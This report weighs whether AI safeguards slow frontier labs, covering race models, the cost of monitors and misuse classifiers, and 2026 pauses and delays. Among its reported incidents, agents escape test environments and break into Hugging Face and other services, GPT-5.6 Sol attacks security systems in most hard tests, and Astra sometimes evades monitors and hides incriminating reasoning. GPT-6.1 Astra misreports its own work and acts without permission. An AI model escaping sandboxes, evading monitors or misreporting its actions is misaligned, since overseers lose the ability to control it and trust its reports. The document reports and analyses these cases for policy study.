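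In the model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, teams' capabilities tend to differ widely, so a team gains little by giving up safety.

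Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and there is never a disaster. But if one team lowers its safety level to 0.9, it wins about 56% of the time and ends up with a working AI about 51% of the time, slightly more than the 50% it would get at full safety. The other team has the same incentive. Once both teams are at 0.75, neither gains from cutting safety further. Each then gets a working AI only 37.5% of the time, and the chance of disaster is 25%. Both teams would prefer to return to full safety, but neither gains by doing so alone.

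In general, each team's safety level *s* equals µ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is enmity and *n* is the number of teams. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and each race it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also loses ε in each race it would have won anyway, and those races are 1/*n* of the total. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*).

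The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues also cover teams that know more. With µ still at 1.5, they give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Lower enmity always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the largest risks and are unlikely to win against many rivals. For example, if µ is 10 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

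Armstrong and colleagues found that teams are always safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. This might suggest that companies should not publish what their models can do. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. In a two-team race with an enmity of 1, a leader with a capability of 1.2 would choose a safety level of 0.8 against a rival at 0.4, but only 0.1 against a rival at 1.1. If it knew only its own capability, it would choose 0.6 in both cases.

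Later models give reasons to doubt this conclusion. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead is decisive. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts the model to two states racing for a military technology and lets luck affect who wins. It finds that, unless small leads are highly decisive, public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less.

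In the 2013 model, each team chooses once, so it cannot respond to what a rival does. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously while the safe level of capability rises at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm goes above that level, both firms risk a common disaster. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back. This is probably the more relevant result for companies that publish risk reports several times a year, since a company willing to go slowly as long as its rival does needs to know what the rival is doing.

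Fudenberg and Koh also found that firms always race when the risk of disaster is low and never race forever when it is high. At intermediate risk, racing and holding back are both equilibria, so two identical industries could behave differently depending on what the firms in each expect of one another. If AI companies are in this middle range, a credible agreement could change their behaviour without changing their incentives.

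Evidence on how people behave in such races is limited. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied people in a two-player race and found that falling behind led to less safe development. This matches the 2013 model, in which weak teams take large risks. But in the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is moderately hostile or not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

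### When companies spend a safety gain on speed

*Racing to the Precipice* cannot test whether safeguards help a company innovate, because it assumes that they do not. In its model, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. Other models cover the case where safety becomes easier to achieve.

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) models companies that can accept more risk in exchange for a more capable system. Suppose a company runs a 10% risk of disaster at its current level of performance, and a new technique would halve that risk. The company can keep its performance the same and cut its risk to 5%, or it can build a more capable system and stay at 10%. Economists call the second response risk compensation. People do the same with seatbelts and bicycle helmets, though usually not enough to cancel the benefit. Competition makes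 the problem worse because companies may use the entire safety gain to outcompete each other, as Modeling Cooperation, which helped build the app, explains in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

Cheaper safety reduces risk when companies cannot easily turn it into performance. Trager and colleagues' model has a "performance boundary", beyond which improving performance further is prohibitively expensive. A company at the boundary cannot trade a safety gain for more performance, so its risk falls. Reckless companies are the most likely to be at the boundary already, so a small safety improvement may help most with them. A moderately careful company is further from the boundary and might use the same improvement to speed up. Only a large improvement is certain to make such a company safer, because it pushes the company to the boundary.

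In rare cases a safety improvement can increase total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. The model does not include the possibility that safety research leads to new technology and moves the boundary outwards. If that happened, companies would again trade away part of the gain.

Risk compensation makes the enabling claim less reassuring than it sounds. A company could truthfully say that better safeguards had let it move faster, even though the public faced the same risk as before.

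Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantified this effect by modeling three companies going through a "takeoff", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At first, the companies use half of their computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. When safety research becomes 25% more productive, they raise that share to 61%, and the risk falls to 66%. It would have fallen to 63% if they had not changed speed. Across the improvements Gan tried, the companies' speeding up cancelled between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

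Whether safety keeps up with performance also depends on the technology. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that divide their computing power between performance and safety. In the model, θ (theta) measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it improves. Suppose that performance and safety both grow with the square root of the computing power used for them, and that a company with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster quadruples the computing power it uses for each. Its performance doubles, and its chance of avoiding disaster rises to about 93% if θ is 0.5 but falls to about 82% if θ is 2.

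Jensen and colleagues also studied races in which one company gets cheaper computing power than its rivals. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous, but a very large one makes it safe, because the favoured company gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. Helping a much more safety-conscious company usually reduces risk, while helping a slightly more safety-conscious one often increases it. By this logic, a company that justifies staying at the frontier by being more careful than its competitors would have to be much more careful, or far ahead, for that justification to hold.

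### Which assumptions favour which claim

The enabling claim is true in these models if customers buy only safe products. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were very safe and performed well. In that case θ is low or even negative, and a company gives up little or nothing by investing in safety. The claim is also more plausible when a company has a large lead, or when taking more risk would no longer improve performance.

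The claim becomes false when safety takes resources from performance, small leads win large prizes, and the costs of a disaster fall mostly on others. All three conditions hold in Gan's model. Gan calculated how much each month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard (the risk added up over the whole takeoff) before companies would accept it. If all three companies follow a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. A company in a race requires 0.083, 33 times as much. Of that, 0.0025 comes from the company's preference for earlier profits, 0.005 from ignoring the harm to the other two companies, and the remaining 0.075 from the fear of losing the prize to a rival.

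In Gan's model, a common rule lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 69 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. Restraint by a single company achieves much less, because the others slow down only part of the way and might not slow down at all if the restraint is small. Their response depends on how large the prize for winning is compared with what each company would be worth anyway. With three companies, if one slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than three times that value, and speed up if it is less. The race to the top that Amodei describes would need some other mechanism, such as recruitment, which Gan does not model.

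These models leave out some of the best arguments for safeguards. Gan omits customer revenue during the takeoff, so a company cannot profit from being trusted. Disasters in the models of Armstrong, Jensen and Gan harm everyone, so the models exclude smaller accidents, like OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, that interrupt one company's research without affecting its rivals. The models are therefore somewhat biased against the enabling claim.

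Formal models are much better at showing the direction of an effect than its size. If safety and performance compete for the same chips and a lead is valuable, companies will take less care than they would under a common rule. How much less depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Gan chose the value of a lead so that the companies in the model would put half of their computing power into research, so the large effect of that value partly reflects this choice. The AI Futures Project's forecasters offered the figures of 18 months and 75% only for illustration, in a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan describes the results as a scenario, not as estimates for any real company.

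### How much a delay or a waiting period delays

The AI Futures Project also has a simulation of how AI speeds up AI research. On 1 December 2026, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used it to estimate the effect of Anthropic's latest measures. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and had adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day waiting period before using a new model to improve later ones. Amodei had proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

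The estimates concern two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, could fully automate AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate nearly all white-collar work.

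| Waiting period | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher (median) | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay in pretraining, by contrast, pushed dangerous capabilities back by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, but the delay in dangerous capabilities is still clearly far shorter than six weeks.

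The main reason is that research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff and models can keep looking for better training methods in November and December, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The company can also keep improving its existing models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that later stages of training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a Superhuman AI Researcher. If so, a limit on perplexity like the one OpenAI proposed would also leave a large gap. Companies could also store up improved methods while the limit applied and catch up quickly once it was relaxed or broken.

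A waiting period does more because it keeps the company from using its newest model for research, which slows the research itself. Suppose a company's current model lets it do research at 1.8 times the normal speed, and a new model would raise that to 2. During a 60-day wait, the company works at 90% of the speed the new model would allow, so it loses only about six days. But it loses a similar amount of time with every new model, and these delays add up. If each model made research twice as fast as the last one did, the company would lose 30 days in a single wait. The AI Futures Project therefore expects such rules to have the largest effect when progress is fastest, which is also when it considers progress most dangerous.

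Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same simulation and got similar results. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, because research continued with a model only slightly behind the newest one. They pointed out that these delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain from slowing down. Their results are a useful check on the calculation but not independent evidence about the industry, because they share the simulation's assumptions.

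In an essay that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both this view and the AI Futures Project's estimate of 2 to 3 days could be right, because a product based on the new model might reach customers weeks late and lose sales to a rival even if the arrival of dangerous AI is barely delayed. But if the estimate is right, Anthropic has given up very little progress towards more powerful AI. The estimate also weakens the case that the delay made the world much safer.

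Lifland describes the figures for the 60 to 90 day period as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions. They also depend on the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company that could exempt minor updates would lose less time. The 14-day estimates are based on the wait continuing throughout takeoff, but Anthropic has so far adopted it only as an experiment.

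The simulation's recent record is another reason for caution. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this meant AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a large effect by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their forecast. They have since moved their forecasts to earlier dates and now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, but they have not determined what went wrong with the model.

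A single assumption can also change the forecast substantially. In the simulation, AI gets better at judging research ideas at a steady, rapid rate. In *AI Takeoff*, the forum user ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI improves much more slowly at one part of this judgment, predicting whether a good experimental result will be useful in the real world. This skill is hard to train because success is hard to measure. The variant's forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was June 2027 with the original rate of improvement and February 2029 with the slower one. That 20-month difference is at least four times as long as the delay Lifland expects from a 60 to 90 day waiting period.

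## Measured costs of running safeguards

Researchers who build formal models have to assume what safety costs, but OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures for some of their safeguards, and outside testers have added a few more. Monitoring uses a noticeable amount of computing. Narrow misuse filters now cost very little to run, but broad ones can make a model almost useless for some professions.

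### Monitoring

OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% applies to inference (running a trained model), not to training. In its monitoring system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If those systems find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

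Before the summer of 2026, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier RL runs. It now requires monitoring for all of Astra's inference with tools, and for all RL training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, use tools. The 20% figure therefore does not apply to pretraining or to weaker models. Within a monitored RL run, it applies to the computing that generates the model's attempts, not to the computing that updates its weights.

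Some coverage missed this distinction. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* described the overhead as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". To see how far off that could be, suppose a company uses half of its computing for inference and the rest mainly for training. A 20% overhead would then add the following:

| Share of inference monitored | Added to inference computing | Added to all computing |
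|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 5% | 2.5% |
| Half | 10% | 5% |
| All | 20% | 10% |

If the company cannot get more chips, it has to run the monitors on chips it already uses for inference. Monitoring everything would then reduce its inference capacity by a sixth, because 20 of every 120 chips would run monitors. Monitoring a quarter would reduce it by just under 5%. These calculations assume a fixed 20% overhead, although the real overhead varies.

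OpenAI did not disclose how much of its computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said the cost came from internal research and customers would not pay for it. But two weeks later, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all customer use of Astra with tools, "with significant compute cost". It gave no percentage, so the August estimate is weak evidence of the cost of monitoring the finished product.

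OpenAI warned that the monitors might also slow or stop harmless tasks, including long-running ones with no obvious link to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who use Astra through the programming interface, the task stops.

Monitoring can also become less effective while its cost stays the same. In OpenAI's tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when told to try. OpenAI might therefore have to spend more on monitoring each new model to catch the same share of problems.

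### Misuse filters

Anthropic has published enough about its filters to show how their drawbacks have changed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., January 2025) describes classifiers that screen both requests and answers. The company trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. An early prototype gave strong protection but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a commercial product.

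The team then expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They tested a version that covered only chemical weapons on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic said was not statistically significant. False alarms were more noticeable in conversations about chemistry. A broader version that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

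The chemical-weapons version added an estimated 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The estimate was based on the cost per token of sampled requests and assumed efficient software. This version also raised the share of attempted attacks that the system blocked from 14% to 95%.

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the older approach with three newer designs and paid people to look for ways around each one.

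| Design | Computing, relative to the older approach | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers (older approach) | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One filter that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small filter first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Internal probe first, larger filter for suspicious cases | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

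Reading requests and answers together made the filter harder to fool, but it cost more because a larger model had to read every answer. The next design saved money by sending only about 10% of traffic to the larger filter. Part of the saving came from general progress in AI models and software, since the updated larger filter alone cut the cost to a third.

The small filter still had to process everything, and it accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation. The final design replaced it with a probe, a simple detector that uses numbers the main model already computes while answering. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model.

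Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final design would add roughly 1% overhead if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. This fits the earlier figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The paper also reports a 40-fold reduction in overhead compared with the single filter, which has more overhead than the older approach. The reduction from the older approach is about 29-fold.

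The fall in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. But Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the older approach, which would make the drop about a third. The 0.05% figure is the more reliable of Anthropic's two numbers because it comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The filter ran in "shadow deployment", classifying requests without affecting users. The figure includes any requests that the filter correctly flagged, so the rate of false alarms may be lower.

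Even a very low false-alarm rate can matter for agents, which may make hundreds of requests in one task. If each request independently had a 0.05% chance of triggering a false alarm, a task with 200 requests would have about a 10% chance of at least one interruption. In practice, false alarms cluster around certain topics, so most tasks would run uninterrupted and a few would trigger the filter repeatedly.

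These results are good evidence that the running cost of a safeguard can fall with practice, as the enabling claim predicts, but they do not show that the cost of monitoring will fall too. OpenAI's monitors already use cheap detectors first and larger systems only when needed, so the company cannot make that saving again. Judging whether an agent had permission to do something probably also takes more context than recognising a question about nerve gas.

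### Sending requests to a weaker model

Anthropic used much broader filters when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to selected partners. When the filters flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. This was initially Claude Opus 4.8. The filters also cover distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one.

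Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Some legitimate scientific and security work would therefore go to Opus.

Anthropic's early data showed that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus, according to *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026). The sessions that did switch included both dangerous and harmless requests, so this figure doesn't give the false-alarm rate. It is also an average over all users, most of whom probably never ask about viruses or software exploits.

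*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reported outside tests in which the effect on Fable depended heavily on the subject. Artificial Analysis saw Fable switch to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable switched about 35% of the time. Vals AI reported that Fable refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

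Vals AI also scored Fable in two ways, once with Opus answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures barely changed Fable's overall score, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. Someone who looked only at the overall score would miss how much the filters reduced performance on these science questions.

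The same results show why sending a request to a weaker model is much better than refusing it. Opus could answer most of the science questions that Fable refused, so a student using Anthropic's app might hardly notice the switch. The switch may be more noticeable on harder work. In Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. Some of that gap may be because the flagged tasks were harder.

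#### Complaints and Anthropic's reply

Complaints began soon after the launch. A press report showed Claude switching models when asked basic questions about cancer. In OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*, an anonymous user doing software security research complained that every question went to Opus. A single anonymous post is weak evidence of how common the problem was, but Anthropic acknowledged that many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad.

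Anthropic replied in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had accepted these false alarms to release the model sooner. It launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked because, it said, waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access "by weeks or months". If so, the filters gave most users earlier access but made the model less useful to biologists. Nobody outside the company can check its estimate of the delay.

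Anthropic updated the biology filter in August, which cut switches on biology questions by about 85% in the company's own tests. Ordinary questions about symptoms or laboratory results now mostly go through, but the company still considers Fable unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It has opened a separate programme that gives verified life scientists access with looser filters.

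Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new cybersecurity classifier, added after Amazon researchers found a way around the old one. The new classifier blocks their method more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging more often than the old one did.

False-alarm rates understate how much safeguards hinder security professionals. Anthropic deliberately blocks penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to try to break into its systems, until it has better ways to check who is asking. A false-alarm rate would therefore include a programmer who is refused help with debugging, but not a penetration tester who cannot use Fable, because Anthropic intended to block the tester.

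The problem had eased but not disappeared by late 2026. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that cybersecurity work triggers switches at high rates even with Fable 5.2. The filters check everything the model reads, so a file or search result can trigger them. Anthropic charges customers for a request that a biology filter blocks before Fable has answered, but not for one that a cybersecurity filter blocks at the same point. The page explains that false alarms are rarer in biology but gives no rates.

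#### Hidden limits

At launch, Fable also had a safeguard that users could not see. When someone asked for help developing frontier models, such as building pretraining systems, Fable still answered, but the safeguard made its help less effective. Willison (2026) drew attention to the passage describing this safeguard in Anthropic's system card, the company's technical report on the model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

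The backlash was much larger than one would expect from that number. Users normally assume that a poor answer is the best the model can do, but with Fable, the safeguard might have made the answer worse. Even people whose requests it never affected therefore had a reason to doubt their answers.

Anthropic soon announced that flagged requests of this kind would switch visibly to Opus 4.8. According to the company's explanation, which the forum user frb shared in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it for weaknesses, so it has to be robust. The company said a hidden one can be narrower, with very few false alarms. Hiding the safeguard had reduced the number of blocked requests, but it had also reduced users' trust in Anthropic.

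### Does alignment training make models worse?

Unlike filters, alignment training changes the model itself and might make it worse at other things. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as a pretrained model's score on general tests minus its score after safety training. If the score falls from 70 to 68, the tax is 2 points. If it rises to 71, the tax is −1, which means the training improved the model's general performance.

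The evidence on whether safeguards reduce a model's general capabilities is mixed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on evaluation and safety, concludes that the studies measure different aspects of the trade-off and do not justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable. The loss also depends on the method. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding artificial training data during pretraining to make models better aligned had only a marginal effect on their general capabilities. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes reducing the loss by limiting changes to the model that would harm its general performance.

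Alignment training sometimes blocks a model's knowledge without removing it. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on questions about culture and found that alignment training made them refuse more of the sensitive ones. On the sensitive questions they did answer, the trained models had an average accuracy score of about 0.66, compared with 0.48 for the base models. This gap may slightly overstate the benefit of the training, because a model can raise its average by refusing questions it would have got wrong. The training also taught the models to follow instructions, which could explain much of the improvement.

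Among the 17 aligned models of known size, a model's size did not predict how many extra refusals its training caused. How the developer trained the model seemed to matter more.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) argues that alignment training can make a model silently override the task it was given. A user may then receive a fluent answer to a slightly different question. This is harder to notice than a refusal, and general test scores can miss it.

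OpenAI's results for Astra suggest that safety and usefulness can improve together. In the company's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better while refusing fewer harmless ones. But Astra is also a more capable model than Sol, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. Measuring that effect would require comparing two versions of Astra that differ only in their safety training.

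### What the figures leave out

Most of these numbers come from the companies that built the safeguards. The main exception is the testing of Fable, but that relied on benchmarks, where difficult science questions are far more common than in ordinary use.

Each figure also covers only one safeguard, while a real request may pass through several. Adding the overheads could overstate the total, because a misuse filter and a monitor might share lightweight detectors. False alarms are more likely to add up. If three independent checks each wrongly stopped 0.5% of requests, together they would wrongly stop about 1.5%.

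None of the percentages include staff time. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards by moving people from other teams. It did not say how many people moved or what work they left. OpenAI's review of its research workloads after the Hugging Face incident also took up engineers' time, and its staff must now be available to respond to alerts within half an hour. For a company with plenty of money but few experts, the staff time may well be a greater burden than a few per cent more computing.

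The value of postponed research is even harder to measure. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reported that in the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure environments on 7 August, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The reassigned chips were still doing useful work, so counting them all as lost would overstate the loss. But OpenAI had presumably preferred to use them for Astra, and an overhead percentage does not include the value of the experiments it had to postpone.

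## The record of delays, pauses and restricted releases

OpenAI reassigned chips in August 2026 as part of a wider slowdown. It had never before paused any of its AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). By the start of December, OpenAI and Anthropic had decided at least eleven times to delay, pause or restrict something for safety reasons.

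Decisions to delay, pause or restrict a release are better evidence than promises, because the company gives something up. But companies choose which delays to make public and how to explain them.

### Eleven cases from 2026

In the last column of the table, "required" means the work could not continue without safeguards under the company's framework. "Chosen" means managers seem to have acted without a written rule that clearly obliged them to.

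| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What went on | How long | Required or chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April | A jump in hacking ability | General release | Use by selected organisations | About two months, until Fable 5 | Chosen |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with broad filters, 9 June | Risk of misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Fable's own answers to flagged requests | Other uses of Fable; Mythos 5 for selected partners | Still in force, but looser for biology since August | Breadth of the filters chosen |
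| OpenAI pauses RL, summer | The Hugging Face incident | RL on the latest models intended for release | Customer products and other research | Two weeks | Chosen |
| OpenAI holds back its largest RL run, summer | The same incident and Astra's abilities | The largest planned run, for later versions of Astra | Smaller training runs and tests | More than two weeks, until 28 August | Partly required |
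| OpenAI slows Astra, 7 August | A possible Critical rating in cybersecurity | Astra work that did not meet new security rules | Astra work that met them | 27 days until the first customers had the model | Safeguards required, timing chosen |
| OpenAI pauses again, September | An agent's escape from a sealed-off training environment | Training and testing of its most capable models | Releases of other GPT-6 models | Unclear | Unclear |
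| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Deception and overstepping in tests | That model's release | Sales of GPT-6 Astra and work on later models | Permanent, but GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November | Mostly chosen |
| Anthropic limits its own use of a new model, disclosed 30 November | Unfinished testing and monitoring | Full internal deployment | Limited internal use | Unclear | Chosen |
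| Anthropic pauses general releases, disclosed 30 November | Misuse filters below its standard | General release of new frontier models | Sales of current models | Until the filters improve | Chosen |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November | No incident; more time for security and alignment | Pretraining of the next model | Other research | At least six weeks, to January | Chosen |
| Anthropic tries a waiting period, announced 30 November | Concern about AI speeding up AI research | Use of a new model to improve later ones | Other uses of the model | 14 days per model, as an experiment | Chosen |

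Only the decisions about Astra are clearly linked to a written rule. In most of the other cases, managers seem to have gone further than their policies required. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' charge, that companies give up on safety as soon as it slows them down. But it also means a different chief executive, or the same one under more pressure, could have gone ahead without breaking any rule.

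### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, including some of the training for Astra, and then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It also moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

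Accounts of what caused the pause differ. Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters on 1 September, wrote that the incident had prompted it, and OpenAI described the pause that day as a response to the incident. But in August the company had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent. The pause may well have had several causes. It was the year's best-known pause, and the causes of less publicised delays will be harder to establish.

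The framework probably did not require this pause. Axios reported that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at a security conference in the first week of August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". At that point, OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra might be Critical, and it had rated its earlier models no higher than High in cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level.

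The framework applied from 7 August. Forlini writes that it had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold, but its wording is less strict. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, so work can continue where managers consider the safeguards good enough, as some of the work on Astra did. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new, more secure environments first.

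OpenAI applied its rule before it had firmer evidence, which came on 1 September. A company looking for a loophole could have waited until then.

The largest RL run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold for more than two weeks. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs four days later.

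Another agent's escape led to the September pause. This suggests the company had been too optimistic in August, unless the agent was running somewhere that did not yet meet the new requirements.

#### What OpenAI got for the lost time

OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had gone wrong and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. The pause probably contributed little to this improvement, which OpenAI attributes to several long-running projects, some of which changed how it did pretraining.

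The incident may also support the claim that safeguards save time by preventing accidents. OpenAI had switched off the production safeguards that protect its public products for the test. It later concluded from further tests that they would have prevented the break-in. If so, safeguards the company already had could have spared it a two-week pause.

However, leaving those safeguards on would have made the test less useful, since testers need to know what a model can do without them. Isolating the test environment more securely would have been better protection. That takes engineers' time, but responding to a break-in does too. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably used $4 million to $15 million worth of computing to investigate what happened, not counting the research it postponed.

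### Astra and its cancelled successor

OpenAI launched Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning about the model. Only selected organisations got access that day. Subscribers and developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The most advanced cybersecurity features remained limited to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to 5 November, nine weeks after the launch.

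Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a frontier company slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. That may be true of slowing a model's development, but OpenAI was not the first to hold back a release for this reason. Anthropic had already kept Mythos Preview from the public in April because of its hacking ability.

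OpenAI then went further and dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had hoped to launch in October, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

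OpenAI confirmed the decision that day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said OpenAI wanted development to be safe both inside the company and when it reached users (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

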